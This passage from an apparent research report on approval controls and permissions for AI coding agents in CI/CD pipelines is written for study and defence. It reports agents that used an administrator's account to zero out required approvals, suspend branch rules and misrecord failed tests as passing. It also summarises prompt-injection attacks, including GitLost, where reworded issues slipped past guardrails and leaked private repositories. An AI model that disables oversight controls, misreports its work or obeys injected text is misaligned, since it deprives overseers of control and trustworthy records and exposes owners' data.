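2. Someone with ordinary write access edits another file, which defines cloud roles. The edit lets a role that could only read a storage bucket write to it as well.
3. Before the run, the system checks the workflow's digest. It matches, so the run goes ahead.
4. Terraform loads the edited file and grants the new permission.

At step 4, the edit moves from the repository to the cloud, although the approval did not cover it. An approval that also covered the second file would have stopped the run at step 3. Hossen made this edit to a local copy of a public project's files and did not deploy anything. The one-file check accepted the edit, but a check of all 44 relevant files rejected it. In another project, changing one line of a settings file reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to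 zero, without changing the approved policy file.

The gap exists only if files can change between the approval and the run. A GitHub job has no gap if it fetches the exact commit (saved version) that triggered it. But some jobs fetch a branch's latest contents after the reviewer has approved the run, and an agent may run an approved command much later in a session. Standing approvals, which let an agent repeat a command without asking, can leave the gap open for weeks. In Codex and Claude Code, these approvals match only the command's text, not file contents.

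### The authority set

Hossen defines the authority set, A(*R*, *t*), as every file in a repository *R* that a run of task *t* is configured to read. It includes the approved file and all the scripts, modules and settings that this file references, directly or through other files. An approval that covers a set of files *S* is sound if *S* contains everything in A(*R*, *t*), and exact if *S* equals A(*R*, *t*). A sound approval lapses whenever someone changes a file the run reads, and an exact one lapses only then. Because Terraform loads every file in a directory, a sound approval must also cover the directory's list of files, so that it lapses when someone adds a file.

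Hossen examined 5,251 commits from 20 public repositories to find out how often the difference matters. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. The table applies these counts to a standing approval.

| What the approval covers | When it is sound | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
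| The text of a command | Never, because it covers no files | 0 | 542 |
| One file | Only if the run reads no other file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | If the list of files is complete | 542 | 0 |
| A whole commit | Always | 5,251 | 0 |

For a single deployment, the simplest sound method is to approve a commit and run exactly that commit. This doesn't work for a standing approval, because the next commit would end it, even though 4,709 of the 5,251 commits changed nothing the run reads. If the approval covers the authority set instead, about one commit in ten requires a new approval. The rate varies by the kind of file, from 2% of commits for access and review policies to 47% for reusable workflow steps stored in the same repository.

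Hossen searched for projects whose workflows and policies rely on other files, so the 54.6% figure does not describe repositories in general. One repository also accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share is 43.6%. Hossen also counted every change to a relevant file, including harmless ones.

Even a sound approval does not cover anything stored outside the repository, such as the software on the runner, third-party packages and the state of the cloud account. It also would not have stopped the password leak in the logging example, because the maintainer approved the script that later printed the password.

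### Asking an agent to name the files

An agent that has already read the repository is an obvious candidate to identify the authority set. In June 2026, Hossen asked Codex (GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to write approval records for four tasks. Each agent attempted each task eight times, and 62 of the 64 runs were usable.

The agents computed a correct digest in 61 runs and covered every relevant file in 59, but 35 of those 59 records also included extra files. For one Terraform deployment, the 16 runs produced five different sets of files. Codex's records covered exactly the right 43 files every time, but two of Claude Code's records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files. Both records had the correct format and a correct digest, so a program checking them would have accepted any later change to the infrastructure.

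The agents were also poor at telling whether a record needed more than one file. When they were able to flag this, they did so in 44 of 48 runs on tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that needed only one. People find the job hard too. Hossen audited 30 candidate sets by hand and could not complete seven.

Hossen therefore recommends treating the agent's set as a proposal and comparing it with a source that the approval system can verify. Terraform can save a plan that includes the configuration behind it, and a later run can carry out exactly that plan. A project can also maintain a reviewed list of files, or have each approval cover whole directories. Covering directories causes some unnecessary approvals, and the directories must be chosen carefully, because in two of the three tasks with several files, one relevant file was outside the main directories.

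Review rules for particular files have the same weakness. Mergify's *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* (2026) describes how GitHub can require named people or teams to approve changes to certain paths. A rule that names only the workflow or policy file would have applied to 246 of the 542 relevant commits.

### Approvals that come from agents

An approval may also come from software. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's AI reviewer can submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths.

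Anthropic followed in November with Claude Approvals, which approves pull requests under a policy that the team writes and keeps in the repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode that only observes. If automatic merging is on and the policy allows it, a change can reach the main branch without a person touching it, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes. A person should have to approve every edit to the policy file, since changing one line could remove the need for human approval, as in Hossen's second example.

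Teams that turn on these products at least choose to let software approve changes. It is harder to know who approved a change when an agent uses a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account.

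The study covers the 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them with agents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects customer data, and planned to use its review rule as evidence. The rule required a passing test and approval from an account other than the author's.

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic updates to software libraries, satisfied this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers of agent work from an engineer's account, though an auditor looking at GitHub would see one colleague approving another's work.

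Manji made some of these decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which, so the 71 merges may include many that a person considered, but nobody can now tell which ones. The other 192 merges may also have this problem. One of the two engineers reported that agents read the code and draft the reviews, then the engineer checks their findings and decides.

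### Merges that failed a second check

Manji also tested whether GitHub had enforced the rule. For each merge, a script retrieved GitHub's records and checked two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that was about to merge, and that approval was still valid.
2. The latest run of the required test on that version had started and finished before the merge, and had passed.

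Approvals of earlier versions and tests that pass after the merge do not count. Checking all 786 pull requests takes only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run the check regularly.

| Period | Merges that met both conditions | Main reason others failed | Control that would have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 103 of 391 | Administrators could merge without approval | Apply the rule to administrators |
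| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 41 of 59 | Agents switched off enforcement around individual merges | Keep branch settings out of agents' reach |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 267 of 273 | An agent merged changes between unprotected working branches | Apply the rule to those branches too |

The most serious failures happened during the transition period. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair over the next two days, agents' scripts repeatedly suspended the rule for administrators. Manji's account had permission both to propose changes and to control the rules for accepting them, so the agents could do both. With enforcement off, a script also recorded four merges as having passed the required test when they had not, because it read a summary of the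 pull request's status instead of the test result.

The six failures in October were milder. An agent had divided a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one before, and it merged seven of them together in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six approvals no longer matched the code the agent was merging, and the new tests had not yet started. The company's rule did not cover these working branches. Before the combined change merged into the main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval and an engineer approved the new version.

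Bashi AI is one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks, so the 27% figure can't be applied to other firms. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and managed both engineers who answered his survey. He used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But the main findings are awkward for a company about to be audited, so he is less likely to have exaggerated them. The counts of merges and approvals come from GitHub's records, while the evidence that agents submitted the approvals comes from session transcripts on his own machine. He checked 30 matches between transcripts and GitHub events by hand, and 29 were correct.

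### Giving agents their own identity

The first remedy is to give each agent its own account and no access to people's accounts. Records then show what the agent did, but on GitHub, permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number of approvals. It recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. Manji adds that the list of owners should name only people.

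GitHub's code-owner rule doesn't apply to files without an owner, so the code-owner list needs to cover the whole authority set. At Bashi AI, the remedy would also fail if agents could still use Manji's account, because he would presumably be a listed owner.

Another option is to require approval of the latest changes from someone other than the person who pushed them. This stops an author from adding unreviewed code to an already approved pull request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes this danger. Older approvals stay in force, however, and GitHub says that dismissing them is safer for teams worried about unapproved additions. The option might have ruled out some of the 71 approvals, because Manji's account had sometimes pushed last to bring a branch up to date, but he had not tested whether GitHub counts such an update.

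An agent with administrator rights could switch off this option or the dismissal of older approvals. The monitoring company Datadog offers an alert for either change, described in *GitHub review settings altered to skip review after PR push*. The alert covers only those two settings and doesn't prevent the merge. At Bashi AI, agents instead set the required number of approvals to zero or suspended the rule for administrators.

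When someone asks GitHub's own coding agent for a pull request, GitHub also does not count that person's approval of it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This rule would probably not have affected the 71 merges, even if GitHub had applied it to Claude Code, because engineers' accounts opened those pull requests and Manji's account approved them.

### Checking the result and recording each step

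Two changes can each pass their tests and still fail when combined. GitHub's merge queue addresses this by testing each pull request together with the latest main branch and any pull requests ahead of it, so the results apply to the code that will be on the main branch.

Anyone with write access, including an automated program, can set the status of a test check unless the project specifies which app must report it. An agent that can push code could therefore also report that its own code had passed. Bashi AI had prepared its tests for a merge queue but had not turned the queue on. A queue on the main branch would not have covered merges between working branches or shown who approved a change.

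Signed records could connect these pieces of evidence. SLSA, a framework for protecting software from source code to release, has a draft source-code standard that asks two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch, according to Manji. The in-toto framework records who performed each step of producing software. Hossen explains that a project using in-toto writes a layout specifying the steps, who may perform them, and rules for each step's input and output files. A verifier compares the recorded evidence with the layout.

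In the Terraform example, such a record could show that the deployment used different files from those the reviewer had approved. But the layout doesn't determine which files belong to the authority set, so the project still has to identify them. A signature identifies a key, so an agent with access to Manji's key could sign as Manji. Signed records therefore help distinguish people from agents only if the agents can't access people's keys.

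### Reading approval from the system of record

Sidot (2026) found in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* that AI reviewers can defer to a false claim that someone has already approved a change. Because an approval mentioned in an issue, comment or log is only a claim, the program that performs the merge or deployment should look up the approval in the system of record, where authorised people record approvals.

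Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* describes how to enforce approvals with hooks, which are programs that can allow or block an agent's actions. If a release manager has to approve a deployment, the hook blocks it until it finds a record of that manager's approval. At Bashi AI, the change log wrongly recorded four merges as having passed the required test. A program that relied on the log would have repeated the mistake, but checking the test result for the exact commit would have revealed it.

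A system of record is only as reliable as the controls on who can write to it. GitHub was the system of record at Bashi AI, and it held 71 approvals that nobody can trace to a decision-maker. Manji argues that a record of a decision has independent value only if the person deciding does so through a channel that agents cannot use.

People also have to enter their decisions in a form that the system enforces. On 16 October, one of Manji's engineers approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes, which blocks merging on a branch that requires reviews.

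### The burden on reviewers

One objection to requiring more approvals is that tired reviewers will approve everything. Their workload is large. Agents start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026). Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% of whom named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their main software security challenge. Half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. These figures show pressure on reviewers, but they don't measure how many flaws a reviewer misses as requests increase.

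In Manji's study, after review became compulsory, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the pull request. In 29 of those cases, the commit had brought the branch up to date with the main branch. One engineer said it took "close to zero effort" to approve again when an update left the proposed changes the same. Such repeat approvals take little time, but they also add little protection and may get people into the habit of approving without looking.

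Platforms can safely remove some of these requests. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that when the shared starting point of a pull request and the main branch moves, approvals survive in most cases that introduce nothing new. For standing approvals, covering the authority set would remove more requests. In Hossen's sample, it would have required about 90% fewer requests than approving every commit, without missing a relevant change. It would have required more than twice as many requests as approving one file, but every additional request would have concerned a file the run reads. The objection is therefore much stronger against approving every commit than against covering the authority set.

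AI approvals further reduce the work by leaving people only some of the changes to review. Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. The drop in reverts is also weak evidence about security, because a team reverts a change only after noticing something wrong, and a leaked password can go unnoticed for months.

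A policy that lets an agent approve "routine" changes would probably have let it approve the logging script. A rule based on what the deployment reads would have sent that script to a person, while still letting an agent approve changes to documentation that no deployment uses. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or repeated test runs. Someone reviewing a deployment script needs to see which settings it loads and who can read its output, as well as the diff (the list of changed lines).

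## Permissions that interrupt a sequence

Someone who reviews a deployment script has to predict what it will do with everything the deployment can read. Narrower permissions limit the damage when that prediction is wrong. Only some permission controls would have stopped the password leak in the logging example, but the others stop different sequences.

The general principle is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even without an attacker. Two of their other principles matter for pipelines. Separation of privilege means an action requires two keys, which different people or programs can hold. Least common mechanism means users share as little as possible,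 because anything they share can carry information between them.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance which files and tools a task will require. It is easier to split the work into jobs with predictable needs and give each job its own permissions.

### Reading and writing in separate jobs

A workflow can limit GitHub's job token by declaring what each job may read or write, but a job often holds other credentials. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) describes a demonstration by Aikido Security in which an issue led Google's Gemini agent to publish a Gemini key, a GitHub token and an access token for Google's cloud. An agent that handles issues did not need the cloud token unless the workflow used that cloud account to reach the model. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

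GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system that turns plain-language descriptions into workflow files, separates the agent from the jobs that can write. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), its engineers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. Check: a job confirms that whoever triggered the run has the required role.
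2. Clean: another job prepares the issue or comment for the agent. It removes control characters and links to unapproved sites, and cuts off very long text.
3. Read: the agent works in an isolated container with read-only permissions. It cannot post a comment or open a pull request, so it records its requests in a file.
4. Inspect: a second AI agent, also without write permission, searches the requests and code changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it reports a threat, the run stops.
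5. Write: separate jobs carry out the permitted requests. The job that posts comments can write to issues but cannot change code.

The agent never holds the key for its own model. A separate program adds the key to each request on its way to the model provider, so an agent that follows instructions in a malicious issue cannot publish that key.

The project's owner chooses which requests the agent may make. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limits include one comment and one pull request per run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, a separate job applies the agent's code changes to a new branch and opens a draft pull request. By default, this job blocks edits to workflow files, agent instruction files, the list of code owners and the files that specify which software packages a project uses. The owner can also limit the agent's edits to specific files.

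These fixed rules are more dependable than the inspection at stage 4. The inspecting agent uses the same AI model as the agent it checks, so the same misleading text might deceive both. A limit of one pull request applies however persuasive the text is.

Owners can also undo much of the separation by enabling optional GitHub outputs that start other workflows, approve a waiting workflow run or, as an experimental feature, merge a pull request. The agent still has no write permission, but a separate job carries out its decisions. If an owner enables both merging and run approval, the project could lose the two points where a person would normally look at the change.

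### A leak through a permitted comment

Even when the jobs are separate, an agent can put private information in an output it is allowed to request. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security demonstrated on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The targeted workflow answered newly assigned issues with a public comment and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

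Researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from sales leadership, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. The agent fetched README files from public and private repositories and included their contents in its comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers tried variations until a small change in wording got past them.

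The agent moved information from private repositories to a public page by posting a comment, which the owner had allowed. Restricting the agent to the repository containing the issue would have prevented the leak, but would also have stopped it from answering questions that depend on code in other repositories. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises companies to treat private repositories that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is sound advice for an agent that reads strangers' issues and replies in public, but too pessimistic for one that only employees can reach.

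GitHub has also added limits on what an agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that attackers can rephrase malicious text until it passes a content filter, so integrity filtering selects items by their author and how they have been vetted. By default, an agent in a public repository sees only content from owners, members and collaborators. The filter acts on the agent's tool calls. The text of the event that started the run goes through the cleaning step instead, so a team should check both routes. An agent that sorts bug reports from strangers needs a looser setting, which brings back the risk of malicious text reaching it.

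### Files, caches and outgoing traffic

Loading agent instruction files only from the protected branch has a minor drawback, which is that a pull request improving those instructions is reviewed under the old version. Blocking the agent from editing these files also prevents a misled session from leaving instructions for the next one.

Caches illustrate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. At Cline, the triage job and the release job had different permissions but shared a cache, which let an intruder move from one to the other. GitHub's separation of reading and writing may not prevent this. In GitHub's diagram of an agentic workflow, the agent's job saves its cache before the inspection begins, so a blocked run could still leave altered files behind. A release job should therefore not load anything from a cache that an agent's job can write to.

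GitHub Agentic Workflows also sends the agent's web traffic through a program that allows only listed destinations, which stops the agent from sending a stolen key to an attacker's server. The program does not check whether data sent to a permitted destination is private, and GitHub itself is always permitted. Someone also has to update the list whenever the project starts using a new service.

### Cloud credentials for one purpose

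How well temporary cloud credentials protect infrastructure depends on the conditions that the cloud's administrators set for issuing them. If the conditions name only the repository, any workflow there that is allowed to request an identity token can assume the deploy role, including one that sorts issues filed by strangers. Administrators can exclude the other workflows by also naming the deployment workflow and the production environment in the conditions.

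A job can use a short-lived credential to read secrets that outlast it. The deploy role's credential may expire within an hour, but the database password works until someone changes it. Some cloud databases accept temporary login tokens instead, and those for Amazon's managed relational databases last 15 minutes. A token in yesterday's log would be useless, but someone watching the deployment live could use one before it expired.

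Terraform plans and applies changes in separate stages, so a team can use a different identity for each. The planning identity can read the infrastructure, and the applying identity can change it, but only after a merge. An agent with the planning identity can propose a change, see what it would destroy and correct the proposal, but cannot apply it.

Read access still carries risk, because Terraform's state file can contain passwords in plain text and planning can run code from a pull request. If a workflow automatically plans an outsider's pull request, the code in it can read whatever the planning identity can. A person should review such a pull request before the plan runs.

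An upper limit on a role prevents later edits from giving it too much power. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this limit a permissions boundary. If *G* is the set of actions that a role's own policies grant and *B* is the set that the boundary allows, the role can normally perform only the actions in both sets:

*E* = *G* ∩ *B*

Suppose the boundary covers storage and logs. If an agent's change attaches an administrator policy to the role, *G* grows to include everything, but *E* still contains only storage and logs. This limit works only if the pipeline cannot create a role without the boundary or remove the boundary from an existing role.

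In the earlier cloud example, the agent attached an existing administrator role to a new machine. A boundary on new roles would not have helped there, and the appropriate control is a list of the roles the agent may attach. Administrators have to update both controls when a project adopts another cloud service.

### Making deletion slow and reversible

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud service refuse to delete a resource. It would stop a single mistaken request like the one at PocketOS. But anyone who can change the resource's settings can usually turn the protection off and then delete it. An agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle needs only one more routine step, so permission to change the setting should belong to an identity other than the agent's.

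Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. AWS waits between 7 and 30 days before it destroys an encryption key scheduled for deletion. Its store for passwords and other secrets has a similar recovery period, but the caller can skip it by requesting immediate deletion. A team should check whether its agent's role allows immediate deletion, and should alert a person when the delay begins, because the period may otherwise pass without anyone noticing.

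Backups in a separate cloud account protect a database's contents from a command that empties it, which neither safeguard does. This works provided that the production account can add copies but cannot alter or delete old ones, so that even a deploy role with full rights over production cannot destroy them. The company can still lose changes made since the last backup, up to an hour's worth if backups are hourly. It also has to pay for storage, practise restoring the data and protect another copy of its customers' records.

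### The logging example, control by control

The table applies each control separately to the password leak. The steps are the agent's edit (1), the pull request (2), the merge (3), the deployment (4) and the public log (5).

| Control | Link it breaks | What remains possible | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job token limited to one repository | None, because the deploy role reads the password | The same leak | Work across repositories needs a separate grant |
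| Separate jobs for reading and writing | None, because the agent may request a pull request | The same leak | An extra job in each run |
| Agent barred from changing deployment scripts | 2 | A person makes the same edit, or the agent changes other code that the deployment runs | A person has to improve the logs |
| Instruction files only from the protected branch | None, because the request came from an issue | The same leak | New guidance takes effect only after a merge |
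| No shared cache in release jobs | None, because the change arrives through a merge | The same leak | Slower releases |
| List of permitted destinations | None, because the job has to send its log to GitHub | The same leak, but not a copy sent to an unlisted server | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Private deployment log | 5 | Project members without database rights read the password | Outsiders cannot help diagnose a failed deployment |
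| Deploy role limited to a named workflow and environment | None, because the script runs in that workflow | The same leak | An administrator has to approve new deployment workflows |
| Deploy role that cannot read the password | 4 | The script prints other settings | The application needs its own way to get the password |
| Temporary database login | None, but the leaked value soon expires | Someone uses the login before it expires | The application has to renew its login |
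| Separate planning and applying identities | None, because the script runs after the merge | The same leak | Two roles to maintain |
| Upper limit on the deploy role | 4, if the limit excludes reading the password | The script prints other settings | An administrator has to extend the limit for new needs |
| Deletion protection, delays and separate backups | None, because nothing gets deleted | The same leak | More storage and slower clean-up |

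Most of the controls fail here because the agent does what the maintainer asked and stays within its permissions. Limits on the deployment and its log are more effective, although no agent takes part in either step.

The best choice is probably to remove the deploy role's access to the password. The deployment can give the application the password's name, and the application can use its own identity to fetch the password when it starts. The deployment script then can't print the password, no matter who edited the script. Code added to the application could still print it, but an application's logs are usually private. A deployment that also changes the database's structure needs some database access, which a team can give to a separate job with a narrower login.

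A private log protects more kinds of data, but a public project would have to run its deployments from a separate private repository.

### Two rules for combining capabilities

Reviewing permissions in detail takes time, so practitioners have proposed short rules for spotting dangerous combinations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these conditions prevents that kind of theft.

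Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, also covers harmful changes. Conffab's 2025 repost lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

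| Case | Untrusted text | Private data or sensitive systems | Outside communication or changes | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| Agent in the logging example | Yes | No | Yes | No warning | No warning |
| Deploy job in the logging example | No, it runs merged code | Yes | Yes | No warning | No warning |
| Whole pipeline in the logging example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
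| Agent that deletes production data while working from its own company's files | No | Yes | Yes | No warning | No warning |

Both rules work well for GitLost, where one agent had all three capabilities. In the logging example, the agent reads a stranger's issue and opens a public pull request but cannot read the password. The deploy job can read the password and write to a public log, but it runs only code that a maintainer has accepted. Neither has all three capabilities, so someone has to consider the agent and the deploy job together to see the dangerous combination.

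Applying the rules to the whole pipeline would catch the leak. But almost any public project that accepts issues and deploys a service would then trigger a warning, so the warning would not help a team decide what to change. Human approval, which Meta proposes as a remedy, would not have been enough either, because a maintainer approved the script.

Neither rule covers the accidental deletion. Willison's rule concerns data theft, and Meta's applies to changes to sensitive systems only when the agent also processes untrustworthy input. Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is misleading for an agent that has production access but reads only its own company's text, as the PocketOS agent did. The label makes sense only for prompt injection, the danger Meta set out to address.

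Limiting an agent to two of Meta's three properties also leaves reviews open to corruption. An agent that reads a pull request and posts a comment has only two, but a misleading comment from it can still help a flaw reach production. Isbarov and colleagues call the lethal trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks, but in their experiments an attacker corrupted a review without using any private data.

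The rules also count the kinds of access an agent has without measuring how much it has of each. Permission to add a label and permission to delete a database both count as changing state. Least privilege limits how much an agent can change, so a team needs it even when the agent satisfies both rules.

### Keeping controls out of the agent's reach

A control offers little protection if the agent can change it. In the access matrix, permission to edit the rules works like a command that can add any other right, so a safety analysis must count all those rights as available to the agent. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation controls must still work when agents are mistaken or misaligned. At Bashi AI, agents used an administrator's account to switch off branch rules that would have blocked their merges.

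GitHub's example of restricting an agent's tools blocks those that delete repositories or change branch protection. This prevents the agent from using those tools to change controls directly, but controls can also be defined in files. If a project defines its cloud roles in Terraform, an agent can propose a broader role in a pull request, and the pipeline will create that role after the merge. GitHub's default list of protected files includes workflow and code owner files but not Terraform files. The project owner has to exclude the role definitions from the files the agent may change, or keep them in another repository with its own pipeline and deploy role.

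Some outputs also give an agent control over the rules. An agent that approves waiting workflow runs replaces the person whose approval GitHub required. In some projects, a trusted reviewer can use a label to let an outsider's item through the integrity filter. Those projects should keep agents from applying such labels.

Someone still has to change the rules when they are wrong or when an emergency requires it. That person needs a separate administrator account that no agent session can use, and the system should record every change. Requiring a separate account will sometimes delay an urgent repair. But an emergency is a bad time to let an agent decide which safeguards to disable, because a tired team is less likely to notice what the agent has switched off.

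### The cost to an agent's usefulness

An agent can write and correct a deployment script without holding the deploy role. GitHub recommends conventional workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that requires interpretation, such as investigating a failed test. The common objection that agents are useful because they can investigate and improvise, and that narrow permissions remove the reason for having them, is therefore weakest for deployment itself.

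GitHub's documentation acknowledges that these controls have drawbacks. Separating writes adds one job to a run. Keeping secrets away from agents involves a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" because coding requires compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine. GitHub therefore lets the agent use the machine's installed programs but not alter them, and hides selected files. The documentation explains how the controls should work but doesn't measure how many tasks agents fail because of them.

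Two experiments measured how much security controls limit an agent's ordinary work. Isbarov and colleagues combined three controls on reviewing agents. Successful attacks fell from nine to two, and the agents could still do four of five ordinary tasks. Also refusing outside authors stopped all nine attacks but left only three tasks. Under the limits that Shah and Kathrotia tested, agents still solved 98% of harmless developer tasks. Both teams chose their own tasks, and the five that Isbarov and colleagues used are too few for a precise estimate. Neither experiment included a deploy role, so the effect of the cloud controls on an agent's work remains unmeasured.

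The objection is stronger when the agent's purpose conflicts with a default. An agent that updates software packages has to edit the package lists that GitHub protects. An agent that reviews outside contributions has to run on pull requests from forks, which agentic workflows reject by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The owner of such an agent has to relax a control or give up the task.

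Exceptions are safest when they are narrow. GitHub lets an owner exempt one file from protection while the rest stay blocked, or have the system open an issue for a person instead of making the change. For an agent that replaces servers, the team can allow it to delete temporary servers but not databases. If the agent also has to replace databases, delayed deletion and separate backups let it do so while keeping mistakes recoverable.
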